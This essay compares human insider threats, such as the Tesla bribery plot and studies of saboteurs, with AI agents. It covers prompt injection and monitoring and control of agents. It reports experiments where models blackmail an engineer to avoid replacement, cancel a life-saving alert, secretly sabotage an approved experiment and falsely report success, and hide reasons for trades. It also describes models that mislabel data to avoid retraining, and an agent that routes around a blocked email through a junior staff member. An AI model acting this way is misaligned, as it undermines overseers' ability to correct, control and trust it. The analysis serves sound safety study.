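In July 2020 an employee at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada received a WhatsApp message from Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian he had met in 2016. Kriuchkov said he was coming to the United States and would like to visit. An FBI agent's affidavit in *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (US Department of Justice, 2020) describes the events almost day by day. The affidavit doesn't name the company, but Elon Musk confirmed it was Tesla.

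Kriuchkov drove to Nevada on 31 July and spent the weekend sightseeing with the employee and two of the employee's acquaintances. He paid for everything, saying he had won money gambling. At Lake Tahoe he didn't want to be in a group photograph at sunset and said he would just remember it.

On the Monday evening, Kriuchkov took the employee to a bar near Reno, where they drank until closing time. He stacked their phones at arm's length and revealed that he worked with a group that paid employees to put malware on their companies' networks. The group would distract Tesla's security staff by flooding its systems with traffic, copy the company's data and demand a ransom. The employee would receive $500,000 in cash or bitcoin. Kriuchkov told him to think about it and tell no one.

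The employee told Tesla's security office, and Tesla told the FBI. FBI agents watched and recorded his next meeting with Kriuchkov, on 7 August. The employee, already working with the FBI, now asked for $1 million, with $50,000 in advance. The $1 million offer reported in many accounts of the case began with this demand.

To reassure him, Kriuchkov claimed that someone the group had recruited three and a half years earlier still worked for the same company. He also said the group could make the attack look like the work of another employee, if there was somebody the man wanted to teach a lesson. Over the following two weeks the group agreed to the $1 million but hesitated over paying anything in advance. Kriuchkov offered to record a video of himself promising to pay, as a kind of contract.

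On 21 August he handed over a phone for contact with the group and said the plan was delayed because his associates were busy with another target. After the FBI contacted him, he drove overnight to Los Angeles and asked an acquaintance to buy him a plane ticket, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020). Agents arrested him in Los Angeles on 22 August. He pleaded guilty the following March. A judge sentenced him to ten months, roughly the time he had already served, and ordered him to pay Tesla about $14,825 for the time it had spent on the case, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot*.

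The employee was able to report the plot partly because Kriuchkov had to say openly what he wanted, so the employee knew it was a crime. The employee also had days to consider the proposal and a security office at Tesla to go to. The US Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* credits Tesla's prompt call to the FBI with stopping the plot. The head of the FBI's Las Vegas office attributed the result to community outreach.

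The employee's character also mattered. According to the affidavit, he cooperated out of patriotism and a sense of obligation to Tesla, and did not ask for payment. A duty to report would not have been enough on its own. Twitter's rules required Abouammo to disclose gifts from people who did business with the company, but he kept the watch without disclosing it.

One employee's refusal doesn't show that most would refuse. Kriuchkov named other companies where he said the group had succeeded with a recruit's help. He may have been exaggerating to persuade the employee, though he also admitted that one project had failed because of the recruit. If he was telling the truth, several people took the money, and only the case where the employee refused became public.

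### How an outsider can instruct an AI agent

The AI counterpart of these approaches is prompt injection. A language model receives everything as one long text, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any email or web page the agent has opened. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts more authority than others, but this training doesn't guarantee that the model will respect those boundaries. Because an agent works by acting on text, it can follow an instruction in an email that an ordinary program would only display.

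Telling an agent to ignore every instruction in what it reads would often make it useless. Suppose a tenant asks her agent to deal with an email in which her landlord requests a meter reading and a copy of her bank statements. The agent should probably send the reading and certainly shouldn't send the statements without asking her. Both requests are in the same email, so the agent has to work out what the tenant would want.

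In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have let an outsider extract a user's private data by sending an email, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers were affected. A month later, Amazon released a version of its coding assistant in which someone had planted an instruction to delete users' files. Amazon withdrew the version and said no customer's resources were affected. These incidents show that outsiders can get instructions into widely used AI products, but they are much weaker evidence of harm than the bribery cases, where the losses are on record.

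Measured success rates for prompt injection depend heavily on the model and the request. In 2026, Biyani and colleagues tested a mild form of it by planting fake shutdown orders for seven models. When the models had no way to check signatures, they obeyed 29% of the fake orders overall, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to 81%.

A company can't use these figures to estimate how often its agent would hand over data. Stopping work is usually a safe response to a doubtful message, so a cautious model might obey a fake order to stop and still refuse to email a customer list to a stranger. The fake orders also weren't tailored to each model over many attempts, as a determined attacker's might be. The figures do show that models available in the same year can differ widely, which is a good reason to test the particular model before giving it access.

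### Is planted text cheaper than a bribe?

Kriuchkov's group expected to spend $1 million on the employee, $250,000 on Kriuchkov and $250,000 on malware, and hoped for a ransom of about $4 million. At that price, only a large company is worth attacking. Planting a message for an AI agent to read costs almost nothing, so even a small business's agent could be a worthwhile target. But the fraudulent phone calls to Twitter were nearly free too. Such calls are the fairest human comparison for prompt injection, and comparing it with bribery exaggerates the drop in cost.

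Repetition gives the attacker a larger advantage. Kriuchkov spent three weeks on one man and couldn't have tried a colleague after the man reported him. Someone attacking an agent may be able to practise on the same model privately, then send the most effective message to thousands of organizations. If it worked on one agent in 200, sending it to 10,000 agents would succeed 50 times. The defender can also keep every malicious message it catches and test each new version of the agent against all of them, which is much faster than training a call centre to resist a particular trick.

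Bribing an employee leaves more of a trail than planting text for an AI agent to read. Fahd's recruits had bank accounts and invoices, Abouammo received wire transfers, and Kriuchkov left a hotel bill and a rental-car contract. An outsider who plants text pays nobody inside the organization, so there is no payment to trace. But if the company keeps records of what its agents read, it may have the exact text, which is better evidence of what was said than anyone's memory of a conversation.

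The Tesla case has no natural equivalent for AI agents. An employee who refuses a bribe knows that somebody is attacking the company and can report it. An agent that correctly ignores a planted instruction may finish its task without reporting the attempt, which leaves the attacker able to try again. The deceived employees at Twitter couldn't report the attack either while they still believed the callers.

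Companies can build reporting into the agent by requiring it to flag any text that tries to direct its actions and send an alert, with the text attached, to a person. Pride or friendship wouldn't hold the agent back, whereas an employee may be embarrassed to admit that she nearly fell for a call. The main difficulty would be false alarms, since harmless emails are full of instructions. If an agent flagged every request for a meter reading, people would soon stop reading its alerts.

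### Does a manipulated agent count as misaligned?

Defining misalignment as any gap between what an agent pursues and what its user wanted is too broad to help much in deciding what to fix. Under that definition, an agent that sends the tenant's bank statements to a stranger is misaligned, because she did not intend it to do that. By the same reasoning, the four Twitter employees were disloyal when they gave away their passwords, although they seem to have thought they were helping their own IT department.

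It is more useful to ask whether the agent would still have obeyed the planted text if it had known who wrote it. Researchers could run the same task twice, once with the text unchanged and once with a clear statement that an outsider wrote it and the user hasn't approved it. If the agent now refuses, it was confused about authority. If it still obeys, the fault lies in its dispositions, and it is closer to Abouammo, who knew whom he was serving. Only an agent that obeys despite the statement should count as having misaligned aims.

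A confused agent needs a reliable way to recognize its user, such as signed orders, and a rule that it must ask before acting on a request that appears only in outside material. Replacing the model may help if the new one is harder to confuse, but it will still read the same emails. An agent that knowingly serves outsiders needs retraining or removal, since it would keep serving them even if its emails were better labeled. Limits on access reduce the damage in both cases.

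Martin and Mercer also raise the possibility that an outsider could arrange for an organization to acquire an AI system that is already compromised, much like planting a spy among its job applicants. The agent wouldn't need malicious text from outside after it arrived, so filtering its emails would miss the problem. They also suggest that telling some models they are happy employees, loyal to their employer, might make them more trustworthy. That might help with an agent whose aims are in doubt, but it would do little for one that has mistaken an outsider for its employer, because its loyalty would lead it to obey the outsider.

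### Defences that work on both

The partial-transfer view fits this evidence best. Defences against deception carry over well from people to agents. A Twitter employee could have hung up and called the IT department on a number she already had. An agent can similarly confirm an unusual emailed request with its user through a channel the sender doesn't control. Both checks work even if the message is completely convincing.

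Defences against bribery don't work well for AI agents. A salary, a conscience and the prospect of prison may all help an employee refuse $500,000, but an agent that mistakes a stranger's text for an order never considers whether to refuse. Treating agents like personnel helps mainly by giving them a reporting office, provided that somebody builds them to use it.

The access view explains why the losses were so large at C&M Software and so hard to prevent at AT&T, where insiders could install software on the company's computers. It is less helpful for Coinbase, because support workers need to see some customer records to do their jobs. A company could show each worker or AI agent fewer records, but an outsider who controls either can still misuse the records it does show them.

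## Do screening, deterrence and warning signs work?

A bribe works only on an employee willing to take it, so employers screen people before hiring them, threaten to punish misuse and watch staff for warning signs. If these measures reliably stop human insiders, there is a good case for adapting them to AI agents. Researchers have learned a lot about the insiders who got caught, but much less about whether anyone could have identified them in advance.

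### What 49 saboteurs had in common

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders at US organizations between 1996 and 2002. The researchers, from the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University, found the cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations. They then traced each case back from the damage to when the insider first thought of the sabotage.

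One saboteur ran a defence manufacturer's computer network, which he alone had built. Angry that his role had shrunk, he moved the company's production software onto a single server and bullied a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. The company fired him for abusing his colleagues. A program he had planted then deleted the last copy of the software. The company estimated the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

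| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The insider had a grievance | 85% |
| Revenge was at least part of the motive | 84% |
| The insider's earlier behaviour had worried someone | 80% |
| The insider planned the harm | 62% |
| The insider had told others of a grievance, bad feelings or a wish to do harm | 58% |
| Other people could have noticed the planning | 37% |
| The insider had a disciplinary record at the organization | 31% |
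| The insider had an earlier arrest | 30% |

A specific event, most often dismissal, prompted 92% of the saboteurs to act. People had already been worried by behaviour such as lateness, absence, poor work and arguments with coworkers.

The high figures for grievance and revenge partly reflect how the researchers chose their cases. The study covered only insiders whose main goal was to sabotage an organization or hurt a particular person, and left out those who mainly wanted money or information. The AT&T workers who unlocked phones for bribes, for example, would not have qualified. The study is therefore weak evidence of how common anger is among insiders in general.

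Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) later used 54 sabotage cases, from a wider set of 150 insider crimes, to model how sabotage builds up. They used system dynamics, a method for representing feedback between causes. For example, a reprimand might make an employee angrier and his behaviour worse, which might lead to another reprimand. Managers can use such a model to look for places to break the cycle. But the 150 crimes came from the same Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon project, so the 54 cases probably include many of the original 49 and can't serve as an independent check on them.

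The British government body then called CPNI published its own study of insider cases in 2013. Its successor, NPSA, uses the study in *Understanding insider threats* to warn employers about staff who join without malicious intent and whose loyalties change later. CPNI's cases were also more varied than the American sabotage cases. Its *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* sorts most of those involving computers into five kinds, including fraud, improper lookups of records and help for outside hackers. An employee who looks up a neighbour's address may have no grievance against anyone at work.

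### The critical path

The most influential attempt to combine such findings comes from two psychologists writing in the CIA's journal. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe four factors that tend to build up in roughly this order before an insider does harm:

1. **Predisposition.** The person already has a vulnerability, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or contacts with a hostile group.
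2. **Stress.** Something puts pressure on that vulnerability, such as debt, a death in the family or a bad performance review.
3. **Concerning behaviour.** The person starts to break rules, quarrel with colleagues or otherwise attract attention.
4. **Poor organizational response.** Managers ignore the behaviour, or react in a way that makes things worse.

Very few employees go through all four, and those who do may still never cause harm, because a good manager or a change in circumstances can take them off the path. Shaw and Sellers suggest giving employees a risk score based on these factors, mainly to help investigators decide whom to look at first. They don't claim the score can predict who will become an insider, and they describe the science of judging security risks as "in its infancy".

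Of 24 convicted American spies in one sample, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Of the spies in another sample, 92% had at least one bad experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government. But a bad experience could be a poor review, a personal conflict or a stressful workplace, and a great many loyal employees could report one of those.

Some other figures also need care. Shaw and Sellers cite research on the financial sector for how often other people could have noticed an insider's planning. All of these figures match those Keeney and colleagues give for their 49 saboteurs, so both sets probably describe the same people. Shaw and Sellers also write that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage against critical infrastructure. In the 2005 study, only about a third of the saboteurs had been fired or laid off. The higher figure may come from different cases,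 but an employer who relied on it would pay too little attention to current staff and to people who resign.

These few studies have also informed material for employers. NPSA's *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk*, a case study of the embassy worker David Smith, lists both the CPNI study and Shaw and Sellers among its sources.

### Why organizations ignore red flags

According to Shaw and Sellers, the Army ignored a recommendation from Chelsea Manning's supervisor to discharge her and psychological advice not to deploy her. Later, after a violent episode, the Army took away her weapon but not her access to classified networks. It treated her as a danger to the people around her but seems not to have considered what she might do with that access.

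Sometimes no one sees all the warning signs. Before Aaron Alexis carried out a shooting at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, police records described his psychiatric problems and risk of violence. But he had never been convicted of a crime, and neither his employer nor the clearance officials looked at the records. Privacy rules can prevent such checks, often for good reason. Coworkers may also keep quiet about a colleague because they don't want to ruin his career, fear retaliation or think the boss likes him.

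Managers can also make things worse by reacting too harshly. One company fired its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and afterwards said he did it because security staff had humiliated him. Insiders have an interest in blaming someone else, so his explanation isn't proof. But an employer loses little by being polite to people it dismisses, provided it also closes their accounts.

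In a discussion published as CREST's *In Pursuit of Insider Risk*, Rosalind Searle, a psychologist at the University of Glasgow, describes another way colleagues can contribute to insider threats. An employee at a technical organization didn't fit in, and his coworkers dealt with the awkwardness by joking that he was "007". The joke finally gave him a place in the group, but Searle thinks it also nudged him towards becoming a serious insider threat. Managers changed over the period, and nobody foresaw the result.

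Searle also found that organizations with codes of conduct had more "moral disengagement", meaning people there more readily excused bad behaviour. Informal ways to report a problem seemed to do more good. This is a correlation, and organizations with a history of misconduct may be more likely to write a code. Still, the finding suggests that an employer shouldn't treat a signed code as evidence that staff are behaving well.

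MITRE, a non-profit research organization, tested how often employees report suspicious approaches by sending staff three messages modelled on ones that foreign adversaries had used, each making the recruiter's purpose clearer than the last. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* puts the reporting rate for insider threat incidents at no more than 39%. The researchers then interviewed people who had and hadn't reported the messages, and found that the two groups differed in their attitudes and intentions. The Tesla employee who reported Kriuchkov may therefore have been in the minority, though he had a much more obvious crime to report.

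A report helps only if someone acts on it. Childs's manager knew for a year that only Childs could administer the network, and Teixeira's superiors twice told him to stop but left his access in place. Senior managers may still give insider risk little attention. PwC's *Insider risk* (2026) surveyed the consultancy's clients between December 2025 and February 2026, and 27% of respondents said their executives saw insider risk as a critical priority. These are clients' opinions, so they do not show how many insiders there are or whether any safeguard stops them.

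### The employees nobody studied

The studies of saboteurs and spies include no comparison group of similar employees who did no harm. Keeney and colleagues found that 30% of the saboteurs had been arrested at some point, but they can't tell whether that rate was unusual. If 30% of other men in technical jobs in the late 1990s had also been arrested, an arrest record wouldn't help an employer identify saboteurs, but if only 3% had, it would be a valuable warning. Keeney and colleagues also caution that their cases may not be typical even of insiders, since many organizations keep such incidents quiet.

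Researchers could fill this gap by matching each administrator who sabotaged an employer after being fired with ten fired administrators from similar companies who did no harm, then comparing the two groups' records from before the dismissal. The people assessing the records shouldn't know who committed sabotage, because an angry email looks more sinister once the reader knows that its author wiped a server.

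Harmful insiders are rare, which would remain a problem even with a comparison group. For example, a company with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom will do serious harm, might have a test that catches 90% of harmful employees and wrongly flags only 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful employees | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 other employees | About 100 | About 9,890 |

The test flags about 109 people, of whom only 9, or about 8%, are harmful. Even so, it is much better than any test that anyone has demonstrated for insiders.

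The list would still help a company decide where to look. Anyone on it is about 80 times as likely to be harmful as an employee picked at random, and a company can discreetly review 109 people's access much more easily than 10,000 people's. But firing everyone on the list would mean firing about 11 innocent people for each guilty one.

The results are far worse with an ordinary warning sign. About 80% of the saboteurs had worried someone. If the same is true of the 10 harmful employees, and one in five harmless employees also quarrels with colleagues or keeps turning up late, the company would flag 8 harmful people and about 2,000 harmless ones. Only 0.4% of its alarms would be right.

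False alarms are more worrying if, as the critical path model suggests, a harsh investigation can push a troubled employee towards doing harm. A company that interrogates 100 innocent people may turn one of them into an insider threat. A false alarm about an AI agent doesn't have this effect, because the company can pause the agent, examine it and put it back to work without causing resentment.

### Screening depends on a life history

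Employers screen applicants on the assumption that their past helps predict what they will do with access. That assumption has limits, since about 70% of the saboteurs had no earlier arrest and most known insiders turned against their employer only after they joined. But screening probably prevents some cases that the studies can't detect, because rejected applicants never get the chance to become insiders there.

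An AI model has no criminal record or past employers to check, but it is much easier to test than a person. Martin and Mercer list four qualities that make a person trustworthy: good intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think all but good intentions apply reasonably well to AI. A company can measure consistency by giving an agent the same request a thousand times. Attempts to measure a model's personality have had mixed results, so a company would do better to test the behaviour it cares about than to ask the model what it is like.

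Even a perfect test score leaves some risk. If a help-desk agent handles 10,000 fake requests without one wrongful password reset, we can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is no more than about 3 in 10,000. At that upper limit, an agent that answers 20,000 real requests a day would make about six wrongful resets daily. The calculation assumes that the fake requests are like the real ones, but an attacker will look for a kind of request that the testers didn't think of.

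Tests can also select for the wrong quality. Martin and Mercer point out that models trained to follow instructions closely tend to be easier to manipulate. A company that chose its agent for obedience might therefore get one that also follows instructions from strangers.

A harder problem is that a model might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. Test data often has giveaways, such as invented names or a fraud that is too easy to spot. If a model used such clues, more tests of the same kind would only make the company more confident in a wrong conclusion. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to behave maliciously in secret, and later safety training neither revealed nor removed the behaviour. The experiment shows that such behaviour can survive safety training, but not how often it arises by accident, because the researchers put it there.

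One partial answer is to test models on real work. In shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues (2026), the rate at which models failed to comply with an order to stop was higher in recorded sessions with real developers than on one of two sets of test tasks, but lower than on the other. The results give no sign that models behaved better when the work was artificial. But the researchers inserted the order to stop in every case, and a model could conceivably have noticed that. Pistillo and colleagues (2026) sensibly recommend controls that would still prevent harm if a model evaded its tests.

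### Deterrence depends on fear

Keeney and colleagues found that 85% of the saboteurs had not considered how severe the consequences might be. This shows that angry people often don't think ahead, but it doesn't show that deterrence fails, because the study includes only people whom the threat of punishment didn't stop. An administrator who considered sabotage but decided against it for fear of prison would never have become a case, so the number of people deterred remains unknown.

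The severity of the punishment may also matter less than the chance of getting caught. Of the saboteurs who faced charges, 83% were found guilty, but only 42% of those convicted or pleading no contest went to prison or jail, for an average of 12 months. Few employees would know those figures, but they would know whether their employer checks the logs. Martin and Mercer describe deterrence as making would-be insiders feel that someone will detect them.

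An AI agent has no salary or freedom to lose, and we have no good reason to think the threat of punishment would restrain it as it restrains a person. Threatening to replace the agent might backfire. In the experiment that Martin and Mercer call contrived, the model resorted to blackmail when the alternative was being replaced. If a company told its agent that someone reviews everything it does, the agent might behave better. But if it did, the company would also learn that the agent behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching, which is a good reason not to give it sensitive work.

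A bank can deter clerks from stealing by prosecuting one who stole, but it can't rely on fear of punishment to restrain an AI agent. It has to limit the agent's access so that unauthorized payments are impossible, or at least reversible.

### Warning signs depend on grievance and stress

Most of the warning signs on the critical path concern a person's feelings and private life. AI systems don't have drinking problems or divorces, and Martin and Mercer note that they don't take out grievances on their managers. A company would probably learn very little by looking for resentment in an agent's messages, since a model can sound angry or cheerful on request.

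Watching more closely after a stressful event is a useful idea for AI agents, for which the risky events are changes to their model, instructions or permissions. A company knows exactly when these changes happen, whereas it may never hear about an employee's debts. It can repeat the same tests after each change and compare the results.

Between changes, the company can rely on logs. Human insiders often leave little useful trace before they act. In 60% of the sabotage cases the insider misused an account, such as a coworker's or one he had created himself, and in 92% of those cases nothing about the account had looked suspicious beforehand. Most organizations noticed the sabotage only when something behaved oddly or stopped working. An AI agent's log can be much fuller, because software can record every file the agent opens, every command it sends and all the text it reads. The company can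 then compare that record with the task it assigned.

Many companies can't do this yet, since most respondents in Baron's survey couldn't very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Even a complete log shows only what the agent did, and a harmful action, such as the help-desk agent's wrongful reset, may look normal. To catch that reset, someone has to check whether the person who asked for it was really the employee.

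Many models also write out their reasoning step by step before they act, so a company can read it in a way it never can with people. If an agent writes that it will skip the identity check to close the ticket faster, a monitor can stop it before the reset. This is better than waiting for a coworker to overhear a threat, since other people knew something about the saboteur's plans or activities in only 31% of cases.

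But the written reasoning may not be the real cause of the action. Martin and Mercer explain that a model produces this reasoning by the same statistical prediction as the rest of its text, so it isn't a literal record of how the model reached its answer. They add that people also give sincere but wrong explanations of their own behaviour. A company should therefore take it seriously if an agent writes that it plans to break a rule, but harmless-looking reasoning doesn't prove that an action is safe.

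An agent's reports to its manager are even weaker evidence. In another experiment that Martin and Mercer cite, a model had been told that its company disapproved of insider trading, but it traded shares on an insider tip and consistently hid its real reasons when it reported the trade. In the shutdown tests without a signature check, most of the models that failed to stop did not mention it. A company that reads only its agents' reports would miss both kinds of failure, so it should check the reports against the log of what the agents did.

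A long record of good behaviour can also create a false sense of security. Martin and Mercer warn that if a model is nearly always accurate, people may trust it too much and miss one very damaging falsehood. The same can happen with a trusted employee. A company shouldn't remove an agent's limits just because the agent has behaved well for a year.

### The case for transferring only some of it

The personnel view is weak on this question. Martin says again in the CREST discussion that the evidence on how to spot an insider is often poor. Nobody has shown that screening or warning signs can reliably identify harmful employees, so governments' use of them on people is a weak reason to use them on AI models. Testing an agent may well work better than vetting a person, but then the case for testing depends on how well the tests work and only slightly on the human record.

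The sabotage cases give the access view some direct support. In 26% of them, the insider could get in after leaving because the employer had not disabled his access. Disabling it would have closed that route without anyone having to judge his character. But 43% of the saboteurs still had authorized access when they acted, so better revocation would not have stopped them.

The partial-transfer view fits the evidence best. Criminal records, fear of prison and signs of stress have no useful equivalent in an AI agent. The organizational side of the critical path does carry over, and the worst failures there occurred when managers had a warning and left the person's access unchanged. A company that deploys an agent should decide in advance which test results or log entries will make it restrict the agent, and name someone with the authority to restrict it the same day.

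## Do AI agents misuse access without being told to?

Most of the human insiders described so far had motives such as revenge, money or attention. The claim that AI agents also misuse access on their own initiative comes largely from one study, which includes the blackmail experiment that Martin and Mercer call contrived.

### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic first ran the test on its own model, Claude Opus 4. It placed the model in a fictional company and let it read the company's email. The model learned from the messages that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened him, although nobody had told it to.

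In June 2025 Anthropic reported that it had tested 16 models from several developers in this and similar scenarios. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. According to The Decoder, Opus 4's rate comes from a text-only version of the test, and Anthropic had tailored the scenarios to its own models. In a more extreme scenario, most models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life.

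This is a fair example of insider misuse because the model needed only the mailbox the company had given it. Critics usually object that the model had almost no alternative. Anthropic's researchers agree that they forced "binary choices between failure and harm" and say that real deployments usually offer better options. But they argue that similar behavior in models from different companies suggests a general risk rather than a quirk of one company's training.

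That reply is only partly convincing. The results show that the problem wasn't peculiar to Claude, but all the models took the same test, so the test could also explain why their results were similar. Because the models had to choose between two bad options, the 96% rate doesn't measure how often an agent with ordinary options would blackmail anyone.

### Newer models may recognize the test

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed the blackmail test without blackmailing anyone, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic thinks earlier models misbehaved largely because nearly all their safety training consisted of conversations in which they had no tools.

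Training on examples very close to the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three similar tests. When Anthropic rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. This is encouraging because those examples are so unlike the blackmail test that they couldn't simply have taught the model to pass it.

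A model may get a perfect score because it recognizes the test. In the document it published with Haiku 4.5, quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld its full results on these scenarios because the model had often written that it suspected a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Recognizing the test therefore seems to explain part of that model's good score, although 7% is still far below 96%.

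Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. In a different scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged its team's work in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. There were too few runs to show that suspicion made it behave worse, but there is no sign that it behaved better.

The independent evaluator METR (2026) raised a similar doubt when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it listed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Anthropic accepts that its methods can't yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

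### New scenarios for 2026 models

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in models released since the original study. They wrote simulated jobs in which another AI model played the people involved, and searched for versions that produced striking misbehaviour. They then ran each scenario 20 times per model and used GPT-5.5 to classify the results. The table totals the runs from 12 models in the first scenario and 13 in each of the others.

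| Simulated job | Misbehaviour counted | All models | Individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent at an AI company, which objects to an approved experiment | Changed or blocked the work without permission | 100 of 240 runs, 12 of them secretly | 2 to 19 of 20 runs |
| Assistant on the laptop of a founder who is hiding a payment to himself | Altered company records to hide evidence | 119 of 260 runs | 0 to 20 of 20 runs |
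| Assistant at an AI company that is about to publish a misleading safety claim | Sent confidential information outside without permission | 9 of 260 runs | 0 to 3 of 20 runs |

These totals don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real jobs. The researchers chose scenarios that had already produced failures and had been adjusted against some models more than others.

The founder's assistant mostly followed instructions, so its failures are closer to those of a clerk who obeys a dishonest boss. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But models in the same scenario also misused their access without being asked. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed the fraud and used the founder's laptop to warn investors after he had told it to take no further action.

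In the research scenario, most of the agents that interfered did so openly. They paused the experiment or changed a file, then told the team, which could at least reverse their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was responsible for 11 of the 12 cases of secret interference. In one, it made the experiment ineffective and reported success, and it disclosed this only when the project leader asked directly whether its summary had left out any changes. In another, the project leader found the sabotage by comparing the finished model with an earlier copy.

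Gemini objected to the experiment because it believed the training would stop a model from saying it withdrew its consent. Its motive was more like the one Snowden claimed than like greed or revenge. To screen for this, an employer would have to find out what the agent objects to and what it does when overruled, because looking for selfishness wouldn't detect it.

### Does a legitimate way to object help?

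Insider-risk programmes try to reach troubled employees before they do harm, partly by giving them somewhere to take a problem. In 2025 Francesca Gomez tested such measures, including an escalation channel, in Anthropic's original blackmail scenario. Her experiment is the most direct test of whether these measures transfer to AI. But the scenario is unusually favourable to them, because Anthropic designed it to leave the model without a good option. An escalation channel provides one, so it should reduce blackmail there even if it would make little difference in an ordinary office.

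Lynch and colleagues ran a similar test with a much simpler task. They showed models records in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether Claude had followed it. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the researchers also told the models that the developer would use records with that label to train future models not to refuse.

| Model | Wrong label, with only two labels available | Wrong label, with an option to decline |
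|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 26.7% |

When the models had the option to decline, most of the answers that had been wrong became refusals. This supports borrowing the idea of an approved way to object. But each model still gave some wrong labels when it could have declined.

A control condition shows that these weren't just reading errors. The researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would train models not to refuse. With only two labels available, Opus 4.8's error rate on the same records fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Models from other developers gave the wrong label in 1% to 14% of cases under the original consequence. The researchers had picked subjects on which Claude models tend to have strong objections, so the comparison doesn't show that the other models are more reliable in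 general.

The labelling result is hard to reconcile with the access view. The model misused its access even though it could only choose a label, which is about as little privilege as a job can involve.

An approved way to object can also fail because the people who hear the objection reject it. In the scenario about the misleading safety claim, Claude Opus 4.5 raised its concern with colleagues, a manager and the company's leaders. The leaders told it they were confident in the result, and at first it accepted their decision. After the product launch, the employee behind the claim resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared drive. The agent then tried to email outside auditors.

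After the company's system blocked the email, the agent gave a nervous junior researcher the evidence and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies. It warned her about the risk to her job and said it wouldn't ask her to take that risk, but it kept sending her reasons to act. Blocking the agent's email didn't stop it from working through a person who had her own access. The table excludes this kind of coaching because the study had no reliable way to score it automatically.

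### What agents have done in live systems

All the failures above happened in simulations. The next table covers incidents that affected real systems, sorted by whether someone had granted the agent the access it used. The last column gives the cause that the published accounts suggest: an error, pursuit of the task by unacceptable means, or concealed intent.

| Incident | What the agent did | Access | Likely cause |
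|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a user's live database | Granted | Error |
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | Made faulty changes that caused at least two outages | Granted | Error |
| OpenClaw at home, February 2026 | Nearly emptied a Meta employee's inbox | Granted | Error |
| "MJ Rathbun", 2026 | Published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Granted | Pursuit of the task |
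| Meta, March 2026 | Posted wrong advice, which an engineer followed | Granted | Error |
| PocketOS, May 2026 | Deleted the production database and backups | Granted | Error |
| Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Opened non-public files | Exceeded | Not established |
| Anthropic's tests, from January 2026 | Got into outside organizations' systems in four incidents | Broken into | Pursuit of the task |
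| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Left a sealed test and attacked another company | Broken into | Pursuit of the task |
| Spanish company, reported September 2026 | Altered personal records and took invoice data | Broken into | Not established |
| Perplexity and two other companies, reported December 2026 | Sought cloud credentials and obtained them at two companies | Broken into | Not established |

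No case in the table clearly shows an agent concealing its intent. This is limited evidence that agents don't do so, because an agent that hid its purpose well would appear to have made a mistake, or the harm would go unnoticed. Many of the reported causes are also based on the companies' own statements.

Most of the incidents in which an agent had been granted access look like poor work. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that Amazon's coding tool deleted an entire coding environment. It also describes the OpenClaw incident, in a milder version than Nebulock's, saying that the agent nearly wiped the inbox even though its owner, who worked on AI safety at Meta, had been telling it to stop.

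In the March incident at Meta, an employee asked an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the employee's approval. An engineer followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours engineers could see sensitive data they had no permission to view. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the engineer should have checked the answer. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, points out that the agent could cause a breach without privileged access as long as a person trusted it. Cutting the agent's permissions would have helped only if that had removed its ability to post.

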